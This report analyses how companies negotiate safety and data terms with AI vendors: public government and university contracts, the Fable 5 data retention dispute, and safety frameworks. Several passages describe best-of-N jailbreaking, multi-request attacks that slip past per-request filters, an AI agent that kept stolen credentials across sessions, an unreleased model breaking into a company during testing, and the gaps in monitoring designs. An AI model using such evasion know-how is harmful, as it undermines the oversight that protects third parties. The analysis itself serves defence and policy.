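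### A clause that limits amendments

A buyer could put the following in a signed order form with OpenAI, or in a signed amendment with Anthropic:

> 1. The attached versions of Vendor's terms and policies apply until this order ends, including during any renewal. They apply to every model Buyer uses, including models released later.
>
> 2. A change that weakens Vendor's duties or Buyer's rights takes effect only if Buyer signs it. Using a service, including a new model, is not consent.
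>
> 3. Vendor may tighten its usage policy to prevent serious harm to others, and may make changes that the law requires. It will email Buyer 30 days in advance or, in an emergency, as early as possible.
>
> 4. If a change under paragraph 3 materially harms Buyer, or if Vendor offers a new model only on weaker terms, Buyer may terminate the affected services within 90 days of learning of it. Vendor will refund prepaid fees for the unused period and cancel the corresponding minimum commitment.
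>
> 5. This clause prevails over every other part of the agreement, including later versions.

The first two paragraphs close the gap for new models. OpenAI has already accepted parts of this approach. Under its standard agreement, OpenAI may not materially reduce certain indemnities in its service terms without the customer's written agreement. Under the version for US federal agencies, it cannot materially update the agreement until both sides have signed the update, but the exception for newly launched services remains. An earlier federal agreement from OpenAI froze its policies at the date of signature but counted the use of any new service as consent to updated policies. The second paragraph therefore mentions new models expressly.

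The third paragraph lets the vendor add to the buyer's safety duties but not reduce its own. This gives the buyer less protection than a complete freeze on changes would, but a freeze would put outsiders at risk for the buyer's convenience. If criminals discover a new way to misuse a model, the vendor should be able to ban that misuse immediately for every customer.

The right to leave in the fourth paragraph also has a precedent in OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*. A customer may object within 30 days when OpenAI brings in a new subcontractor to handle the customer's data. If they cannot resolve the objection, the customer may terminate the affected services and get back prepaid fees.

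The minimum commitment can matter more than the refund. Suppose a company commits to spending $3 million over three years, pays $1 million in the first year and then rejects an update. If it terminates without cause under OpenAI's standard agreement, the remaining $2 million becomes due immediately. Under the sample clause, the company would owe nothing more if the update affected everything it bought.

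If a vendor objects that it cannot manage different frozen terms for each customer, the buyer could drop the first two paragraphs and extend the fourth to any change that weakens its terms. The vendor could then keep a single agreement for everyone, and would lose money only if it made that agreement worse.

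## Negotiated agreements that are public: OpenAI's US federal version and others

Outsiders rarely see what a company has negotiated with a frontier AI vendor. Section 10 of OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either side from making public statements about the agreement without the other's written permission, so a company that had won a strong safety term could not announce it unless OpenAI agreed.

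The published agreements come mostly from public bodies, which often have to disclose their contracts. In the US federal version of its agreement and in its contract with California State University (CSU), OpenAI gave up terms that most customers accept. Neither agreement contains a promise about how OpenAI tests its models or decides to release them. This is weak evidence about private companies, which may have obtained such promises in side letters (separate signed letters that modify a contract) or in very large deals that nobody has published.

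### OpenAI's version for federal agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole US government, approved the federal version on 30 April 2026. This version consists of an edited copy of the standard agreement, a Government Addendum with further changes, and two more addenda on cloud security and personal data.

| Subject | Standard agreement, May 2025 | Federal version, April 2026 |
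|---|---|---|
| Discontinued services (2.3) | No refund | Refund for the unused period |
| Reduced functionality (2.3 and addendum) | The customer may leave | No material reduction without the agency's consent |
| Weakened security (5.1) | Five business days to leave, counted from the update | Five business days, counted from when the agency learns of the update |
| Suspension (8.2) | If the law requires it, after a policy violation, or in a "Security Emergency" | If the law requires it or in a "Security Emergency" |
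| Leaving early (11.3) | Unpaid minimum commitment usually falls due at once | OpenAI deleted this sentence |
| Customer's indemnity (13.2) | No cap | Warranties replace it |
| Liability cap (14.2) | Twelve months' fees | The same, with new exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence |
| Disputes (15) | Private arbitration | The procedure in the Contract Disputes Act |
| Updates (16.13) | OpenAI alone judges which updates are material | Material updates need both signatures |

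GSA may have obtained less than the table shows, because OpenAI revised its standard agreement in January 2026 and may have given some of these changes to every customer.

Under section 2.3, an agency that prepays $1.2 million for a year gets a $400,000 refund if OpenAI discontinues the service after eight months. But the clause covers discontinued "Services", and OpenAI could argue that replacing one model with another only updates a service. A buyer that depends on a particular model should name it in the clause.

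The change GSA negotiated to OpenAI's suspension rights weakens one of the few tools that protect third parties. OpenAI can no longer suspend an agency just for breaking its usage policy. It can still act in a Security Emergency, defined broadly to include any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. For example, OpenAI could suspend access if an agency's staff used a model to break into a company's computers. But if the agency broke a rule without creating a security risk, a risk of harm or legal liability, OpenAI would have to bring a claim and keep providing the service in the meantime.

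Replacing the indemnity with warranties limits what an agency can owe, because the liability cap applies to warranties but not to indemnities. The agency warrants that it will not breach the agreement, that its applications will not lead outsiders to sue OpenAI, and that its content will not infringe anyone's rights. Suppose an agency pays OpenAI $4 million a year, and members of the public win $30 million from OpenAI over an application the agency built. Under the standard agreement, the customer would owe OpenAI the full $30 million. Under the federal version, OpenAI could sue for breach of warranty but would ordinarily recover at most $4 million.

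The new exceptions to the cap are the only changes that concern physical harm. If OpenAI's negligence contributed to someone's death and the agency had to pay compensation, the cap would not limit the agency's claim against OpenAI. The agency would still need a legal basis for that claim, since OpenAI's indemnity covers only intellectual property. The victim's family gains nothing directly, because the federal version still excludes third-party beneficiaries.

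The dispute procedure also affects how much the public learns. A claim under the Contract Disputes Act starts with the government's contracting officer, whose decision a board of contract appeals or a federal court can review. These boards and courts generally publish their rulings, whereas an arbitrator's ruling on a private company's safety term would probably stay confidential, so other buyers could not learn from it.

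### Which changes a private company could hope to win

Federal law explains most of the differences. The Government Addendum states that it modifies terms that conflict with procurement laws and regulations. For example, the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, which rules out an uncapped indemnity. GSA's purchasing rules require both sides to sign material changes to a supplier's terms. Other federal rules let agencies end most contracts for convenience, so OpenAI could hardly keep a sentence requiring customers who leave early to pay the rest of their minimum commitment.

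The exceptions to the cap probably come from stock government wording too, because they refer to the "Licensor", a name the agreement does not otherwise use for OpenAI.

A private company cannot cite any of these laws, and OpenAI can answer that the government is a special case. The better precedents are changes that the addendum does not attribute to procurement law, such as the refund for discontinued services and the rule that counts the five days from when the customer learns of weaker security. Both would be small concessions, and OpenAI would struggle to defend a deadline that can pass before the customer knows it has started.

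A company could also ask, on commercial grounds, for the changes that the law required in the government's version. It might offer to replace its indemnity with warranties, as the government did, and accept a liability cap higher than twelve months' fees in exchange. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse if the company planned to build a risky application, but less if only the company's own employees would use the model.

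For safety terms, the most useful change would be to delete the sentence in section 11.3 that makes leaving early expensive. Private companies have no general right to end contracts for convenience, so they would have to negotiate this change. It should be easier to get if it applies only to specified safety failures.

### Safety duties that run toward OpenAI

The federal version makes the agency responsible for reporting misuse to OpenAI. This duty appears in the addendum for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. An agency that builds an application on OpenAI's FedRAMP service must monitor what users do with it and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe abuse. It must also have a person review code written by the model before using it in a live system. If the application is a chatbot, the agency must restrict it to certain topics or base its answers on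 trusted documents.

These rules are sensible. The agency must report surges in abuse to OpenAI, and a private buyer could ask OpenAI to match that duty by reporting when the same abuse appears elsewhere.

In return, OpenAI promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its FedRAMP authorisation while the agreement lasts. FedRAMP involves outside assessment, so OpenAI has committed to continuing external scrutiny of its information security, though not of its models' dangerous capabilities. A buyer could use similar wording for outside model testing. "Reasonable efforts" would let OpenAI lose an evaluator through no fault of its own without breaching the contract, which makes the promise weaker but easier to obtain.

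The agency's right to refuse a material reduction in service could work against safety. If OpenAI wanted to restrict a feature that criminals were exploiting, the restriction might count as a material reduction and need the agency's consent. OpenAI could probably rely on its emergency powers in a serious case. A private buyer that wants the same right should exempt changes that prevent serious harm.

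The government may not have needed to put model testing in a purchasing agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a separate agreement in August 2024 that let the government's US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) test their models. Private companies usually have no such alternative, so most can only ask for testing in the purchasing contract.

### OpenAI's agreement with California State University

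In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to California State University (CSU) for $16.92 million over 18 months. CSU bought 40,000 licences at first and 500,000 from July. The contract's wording suggests who wrote each clause, because OpenAI's clauses call the company "OpenAI", while those that seem to come from CSU's templates usually call it "Contractor".

Most of the "Contractor" clauses protect data. OpenAI must report any unauthorised use or disclosure of university data within 72 hours. The report must state what happened and when, which data were involved, who received them, and how OpenAI will prevent a recurrence. OpenAI must also reimburse CSU for investigating the incident and notifying the people affected. CSU can raise the security standard on its own by requiring OpenAI to change its security plan as the university's requirements change.

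CSU's contract with OpenAI does not cap liability for breaches of confidentiality. If OpenAI had leaked students' conversations in December 2025 and the leak had cost CSU $40 million, CSU could have claimed the full amount. OpenAI's current standard agreement would have limited the claim to the previous year's payments, about $17 million. If OpenAI had instead released a model without testing it, the cap in CSU's contract would have applied unless OpenAI had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

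CSU also got better termination rights. OpenAI must give 60 days' notice before it materially weakens its security, and CSU may then terminate and get a refund for the unused period. The same refund applies if an update materially reduces what the service can do. OpenAI may suspend CSU for a policy violation only if CSU fails to correct it. Disputes go to the courts in San Francisco instead of arbitration.

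One sentence in the warranties might cover model safety. OpenAI promises to perform its services professionally, "in accordance with prevailing industry standards". Frontier developers commonly test new models for dangerous capabilities, so CSU could argue that skipping those tests would breach the warranty. OpenAI would reply that the sentence concerns how its staff serve the university, not how it develops models. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, but a buyer could settle the question by adding "including standards for testing models before release" to the warranty.

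### An accessibility clause that could serve as a model

The best precedent for a safety term in the CSU contract is its accessibility clause. CSU has a legal duty to make its software accessible to disabled users. OpenAI warrants that outside auditors test its products for accessibility, and agrees to share the results. If the results show that the service would prevent CSU from meeting its duty, OpenAI has 90 days to fix the problem. If it cannot, CSU may end the contract.

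OpenAI has therefore already accepted an outside test, disclosure of the results, a deadline and a right to terminate in a single clause. A buyer could use the same structure for dangerous capabilities:

> Vendor will have an independent organisation test each new model for the dangerous capabilities listed in the order form, and will share the results with Buyer. If the results show that Vendor's safeguards do not adequately control any of those capabilities, Vendor has 90 days to correct this. If it does not, Buyer may terminate for cause and Vendor will refund prepaid fees.

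The last sentence differs from CSU's contract, which calls the termination "for convenience" and provides no refund in this case. A termination for convenience would also make any unpaid minimum commitment due.

Ninety days may be too long for a serious danger, so a buyer might want the right to stop using the model, and paying for it, in the meantime. Persuading the vendor to accept the clause at all is harder. CSU could point to a law it would break by buying an inaccessible product, but a retailer would not usually break any law by buying a model that could help someone else build a weapon.

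### A flaw in the order of precedence

CSU's contract ranks the service-specific terms first and the order form last, whereas OpenAI's current standard agreement gives priority to the order form. The service-specific terms are a web page that OpenAI can rewrite, so this ranking could undermine the terms CSU negotiated.

As under the standard agreement, using a newly added service brings in the latest version, which could then override what CSU negotiated. Section 2.1 supports the opposite reading, since it voids "Terms of Service" and rejects additional terms that CSU has not approved in writing. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. No clause in the contract lets OpenAI amend the main agreement alone, but this ranking could still let it change the terms without CSU's approval.

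The two agreements compare as follows on the five demands:

| Demand | Federal version | CSU |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to a safety framework | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident notice | Breaches of personal data, within 72 hours | Misuse or disclosure of university data, within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Information security only | Information security and accessibility only |
| Notice of model changes | Consent to material reductions in service | Notice of material reductions in service |
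| Termination rights | General federal rights, none tied to model safety | After weaker security or reduced functionality, with a refund |

### What universities used their leverage for

University of California campuses buy under a separate agreement. The university's *OpenAI* (2024) summarises the agreement's main benefits as confidentiality, security and a promise to meet an accessibility standard within 12 months. It lists nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. The project team was mostly technology managers, security specialists and procurement staff, with help from the university's lawyers. A buyer that wants safety terms may need to make someone on its team responsible for requesting them.

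Universities have also pressed for lower prices. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* reports that the university's annual price per user fell from $240 to $144. LAist found in public records that CSU's first contract gave it a much better rate than other universities paid, though CSU bought far more licences. Its licences were also more limited than the standard education product, which CSU could upgrade a user to for $5.50 a month.

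California State University (CSU) renewed its contract with OpenAI in 2026 for three years at $13 million a year, according to Local News Matters (2026). Some faculty members objected on ethical grounds, and one professor cited lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and psychological harm. CSU's *CSU AI FAQ* lists data privacy as the main reason for choosing OpenAI again, followed by continuity and price. It does not mention how OpenAI tests its models. CSU plans to place its own mental health notices in the service, so the buyer will provide at least part of the response to the danger to users.

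The low price may have left CSU little room to demand more. The new agreement costs $1.60 per user per month, while the closest competitor asked for $8.00. For the planned 675,000 users, that is about $13 million a year against $65 million, so OpenAI could have refused a safety term without much fear of losing CSU. But the low price also suggests that OpenAI badly wanted CSU's students as users, and a promise to share test results might have been easier to grant than the discount.

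### Contracts filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission

Companies that sell shares to the US public must file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rules generally exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the company depends substantially on them. An insurer's purchase of Claude would therefore rarely appear in the insurer's or Anthropic's filings. Companies may also redact terms that they keep private and that are not material to investors. Filed contracts are more likely to show a vendor's dealings with its cloud suppliers than an ordinary customer's safety terms.

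Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a safety duty outside its sales contracts. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Customers cannot enforce this duty because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over it. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of them or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large corporate customer could buy that many shares, but courts defer heavily to directors who make an informed and disinterested decision. A contract that required Anthropic to run a specific test would be much easier to enforce.

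The filing is also relevant to customers' leverage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's compute commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. If many customers asked for the same safety term, Anthropic would have a financial reason to consider it. Losing one small customer would barely affect its revenue.

### What contract statistics can and cannot show

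The available figures cover AI vendors in general. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article from Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software generally. The data come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
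| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor claims more rights over customer data than the service requires | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for third-party intellectual property claims. AI vendors promised less and claimed more than other software companies. But Mack calls the AI contracts "a sampling" and doesn't say how many there were. If there were only 24, for example, 17% would mean four contracts.

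The figures also don't reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms well. Both companies offer the intellectual property indemnity that two-thirds of the sample lacked. OpenAI also warrants that its services match their documentation, and its standard agreement bars it from using customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. A buyer who called OpenAI's terms typical of the industry would understate what it already offers. None of these percentages measures promises about model safety.

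TermScout's ratings would not fill that gap. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* (2026) describes more than 750 data points on each contract, including liability caps and the types of damages that each side waives. But the company's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the ratings leave out AI-specific clauses, such as those on model transparency and security, because market norms are still forming. A high rating therefore does not show whether the vendor has promised to test its models.

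### What lawyers report from negotiations

Law firms see contracts that the public doesn't, though they publish their observations to attract clients. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reported that sophisticated buyers were pushing for performance warranties, governance and audit rights, and liability tied to results. Vendors resisted some of these demands but were slowly becoming more flexible where AI performed critical tasks. The firm saw more contracts with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results.

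Morgan Lewis advises both buyers and vendors, so it is less likely to exaggerate for one side. But it gives no numbers and does not separate frontier developers from companies that build products on their models. A firm selling an AI tool for processing invoices can promise 98% accuracy on invoices, but OpenAI would find such a promise much harder to make because its customers use the same model for thousands of purposes.

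Advice for buyers shows similar priorities. Business Law Today (2024) published a model addendum that favours the buyer, with key provisions on data ownership, security, warranties, indemnities, bias and liability. Of these subjects, only bias mainly concerns outsiders, such as job applicants whom a model might treat unfairly. A lawyer who starts from this list would have to add the five safety demands.

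The National Law Review suggests that when a vendor refuses to indemnify a customer for biased or inaccurate output, as it may, the buyer can use the refusal to negotiate duties to detect such output or have people review it. The vendor avoids an unpredictable bill, and the buyer gets a promise that may prevent the harm. The same tactic could work for model safety. A buyer could ask OpenAI to pay for any harm that an inadequately tested model causes and, if OpenAI refuses, as is likely, ask for the test results instead.

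## Claude Fable 5: how buyers got a data retention rule changed

In 2026 large buyers got Anthropic to redesign a data retention rule that it had attached to its most capable models as a safety measure. The rule conflicted with the buyers' efforts to protect their own data. Nothing public suggests that they used a contractual right to get the change. Some of them held off on using the new model until Anthropic offered an alternative.

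### What zero data retention covers

Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep business customers' prompts and the model's replies for about 30 days. Under a zero data retention agreement, the vendor discards them once it has processed the request.

Such agreements have always had limits. Anthropic must approve each customer, and the agreement covers only its API (the interface a company's software uses to send requests to Claude) and tools that use the customer's API key. Anthropic may still store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of harm, so it might know that a classifier flagged a request but no longer have the text.

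### The rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, but adds safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, published the same day, made it a new condition of using either model that Anthropic would store every prompt and reply for 30 days, whichever platform the customer used.

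Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data. Customers with zero data retention could still use it on all older models, but not on the newest ones.

Section F of Anthropic's service-specific terms, which was not in an earlier version, overrides zero data retention promises for "Covered Models". Customers with those promises still had to agree before Anthropic stored their data. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an administrator picks a workspace (a separate area of the company's account), selects 30-day retention and accepts section F in a dialog box. Until then, any request to a Covered Model from that workspace returns an error. A bank could use Fable 5 for marketing texts in one workspace and an older Claude model for client files in another.

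This made it hard for a customer to claim a breach of contract, since nothing changed until the customer agreed. But the administrator who agrees doesn't have to be a lawyer, so a company that has negotiated zero data retention should decide which of its staff may give it up.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data from Amazon Bedrock stays with AWS and data from Google's cloud platform stays with Google. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention needs a separate Azure subscription to use the new models.

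### Why Anthropic wanted to keep the data

Some attacks look harmless when each request is checked alone. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In one conversation, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter that deletes each request after checking it might let both through.

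Anthropic's example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Hundreds of near-copies from the same account are strong evidence of an attack, even though a single odd prompt is not. Anthropic also mentioned state espionage and data extortion. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions during an operation against roughly 50 organisations.

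Attackers can also steal customers' credentials. A thief who uses a retailer's API key looks like the retailer until someone compares the thief's requests with the retailer's usual ones. Storing the data therefore gave buyers some protection, but it mostly protected outsiders whom an attacker might target.

### Why regulated companies objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from buyers. A firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, update its contracts with them, and audit the storage. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

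If a law firm asks Fable 5 to analyse the malware that criminals used against a client, the request might trigger a cybersecurity classifier, and one of Anthropic's approved reviewers could then read privileged material. Anthropic logs every such access, but the firm has a duty to keep outsiders from reading the material at all.

Anthropic's description of this human review also became looser. In June it allowed review only if its systems flagged a conversation for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked for review in writing. The current page gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when reviewers may look. Section F, the part that binds the customer, simply lets Anthropic perform safety reviews.

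Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in The New York Times' copyright suit, including logs that users had deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The article also says that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

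*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because data storage broke privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That claim is probably too strong, because the regulation lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract, and the obstacles Anthropic describes were mostly about confidentiality and the work of approving a new supplier.

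### How buyers reacted

The best-known objector was Microsoft, which both sells and uses Claude. A day after the release, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Fable 5 was missing from Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot. Employees could still use other Claude models, which ran under zero data retention. Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new policy, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Fable 5 to its customers.

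The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. DeepLearning.AI's article also reports that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number.

Other buyers supported the rule. Anthropic published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe when it announced the rule. In September, Stripe also endorsed the replacement, praising the option to keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

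Nobody has published how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. The loss would be hard to measure because the US government also blocked Fable 5 for a time in June under an export-control directive, and either the rule or the block could explain low use that month. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a way around the model's safeguards.

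In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it kept the rule, calling it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

### What Anthropic offered on 1 September

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models and previewed a new monitoring system. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would relax its data retention rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

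Under EFS the monitoring continues, but the customer can hold the data:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's replies go into storage that the customer controls, for example in its existing Amazon or Google cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
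3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security staff receive the alert, look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

Anthropic's employees do not review the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

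The customer still has to keep the data for a time. DeepLearning.AI's article gives the same 30 days, but The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies. A company that has promised clients it will delete everything immediately should settle the retention period in writing before it signs up.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this arrangement to Fable 5.2, released in November, and limits it to the customer's own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

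### Where things stand in December 2026

EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, whose owner objected most visibly to the rule, is still to come. Customers must apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access.

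Anthropic has not dropped the 30-day rule, despite the title of Willing's article. The rule remains the default for every Mythos and Fable model, and section F is still in the contract. A small clinic that Anthropic considers ineligible faces the same choice it did in June.

EFS's beta label may limit Anthropic's liability for it. Under the service-specific terms, Anthropic provides beta services "as-is" and is liable for at most $1,000 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. If EFS counts as a beta service and a fault in it exposes a bank's client files, the bank might recover no more than $1,000. A buyer should ask Anthropic to exclude EFS from that limit.

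### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, while the content stays in the customer's storage or in OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys.

| | Where the content is | Can monitoring compare requests over time? | Who receives alerts | Can the vendor's staff read flagged content? |
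|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | Anthropic | Yes, approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary zero data retention | Not stored, with some exceptions | Hardly | Anthropic keeps classifier results | Generally no |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's storage | Yes | The customer | No |
| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's | Yes | The customer; OpenAI sees the type and severity | No |

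The most important difference for outsiders is who is told about suspected misuse. OpenAI learns the type and severity of misuse its system suspects, and can use this to decide whether to act against the customer. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic describes only alerts that go to the customer. If the customer's own managers were behind the misuse, they would be investigating themselves. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, so it could catch some of this misuse.

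OpenAI's promise of zero data retention is also weaker than its August announcement suggested. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot normally read. It may instead let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A buyer that chose OpenAI over Anthropic to avoid retention could therefore still face it later, but only if OpenAI applied the exception to that buyer specifically.

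### What gave the buyers leverage

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, manufacturing, telecoms, law, retail and the public sector. These customers included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. The figures come from Anthropic's announcement and cover all the companies it consulted, which had not necessarily refused to use Fable 5. Still, a vendor would find it hard to ignore so many large customers with the same complaint.

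The banks also negotiated as a group. Eight members of an industry body, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, spent months with Anthropic defining who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A single bank might have won a private exception, but the group got a product that other companies can apply for.

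OpenAI's offer more plausibly affected the temporary arrangement than EFS itself. Anthropic's change came to light a day after OpenAI's announcement, but if the banks had been working with Anthropic for months, the design of EFS must have begun before then. Anthropic could have kept its rule until EFS was ready, but a customer that could not wait would then have had a reason to move to OpenAI.

Contract rights seem to have contributed little to the change. No public report describes a customer suing, terminating for cause or withholding payment over the rule. Customers didn't need to, because they could refuse the new model and keep using the older ones on the old terms. That would not have worked if Anthropic had applied the rule to a model they already depended on.

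The buyers gained little contractual protection. Unless a customer has negotiated a signed amendment, its zero data retention on Fable 5.2 depends on an arrangement that Anthropic may withdraw.

### Did the buyers weaken safety?

The buyers demanded privacy and used their leverage against a measure that mainly protected other people. For almost three months, from 1 September until the beta began, eligible customers could use Fable models without the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic still kept its classifier results, so it might have noticed an account that triggered the classifiers hundreds of times, but it would have had much more trouble detecting an attack in which every request looked innocent.

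EFS may also miss attacks that the June rule would have caught. Suppose a criminal steals API keys from five companies and uses each for one part of an attack. Under the June rule, Anthropic held the data from all five companies and could compare it. With EFS, the data is in five separate accounts, and Anthropic has not explained how far its systems can connect findings across them.

But the June rule gave no protection when a company refused it. A bank that stayed on an older Claude model kept its zero data retention, and Anthropic checked its requests one at a time. If that bank now moves to Fable 5.2 with EFS, it gets monitoring over time, which it never had. Its security staff can also tell better than Anthropic whether an unusual request came from an employee or a thief.

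The buyers probably improved the design, at least for large regulated companies. A bank has strong reasons to act on an alert about stolen credentials or an AI agent that breaks into its internal databases. The temporary arrangement, however, was a concession that weakened safety. This assessment of EFS could change if Anthropic opens it to companies it knows less well, or if it detects much less than the June rule did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its system when DeepLearning.AI compared them.

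A buyer that wants to keep its data without weakening the protection of outsiders could offer the vendor something in return:

> Vendor may check Buyer's use of any model, including later models, for serious misuse. The prompts and replies it checks stay in storage that Buyer controls, and Vendor's staff may read them only with Buyer's written consent or if the law requires it. Buyer will investigate each alert within two business days and tell Vendor whether it found misuse and how it responded. If Buyer does not, Vendor may suspend the users concerned. This clause prevails over Vendor's retention terms, including later versions.

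The duty to report back lets the vendor learn about confirmed misuse and look for the same pattern among its other customers. A large bank could probably meet the deadline with its existing security staff, but a smaller company might need longer.

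## Writing a developer's published safety framework into a contract

A buyer that wants a say in how a vendor tests and releases its models can make the vendor's published safety framework part of the contract instead of writing rules from scratch. The vendor would find it awkward to call its own framework unreasonable. But Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their frameworks since 2025, and much of what remains is too vague to enforce. A buyer will usually get more from a short list of specific duties taken from the framework than from a promise to follow the whole document.

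### What the current frameworks promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. For each dangerous capability, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, but Anthropic commits only to its own plans. For example, if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to such a weapon and to advise policymakers.

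Anthropic's firmest promises are about disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but says these are not "hard commitments".

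OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI first put a model in the Critical category in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

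OpenAI is also rewriting this framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By then OpenAI had made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the system adds about 20% to their computing costs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for such training safeguards as still in progress. A buyer that attaches the 2025 version to its contract would get none of these changes.

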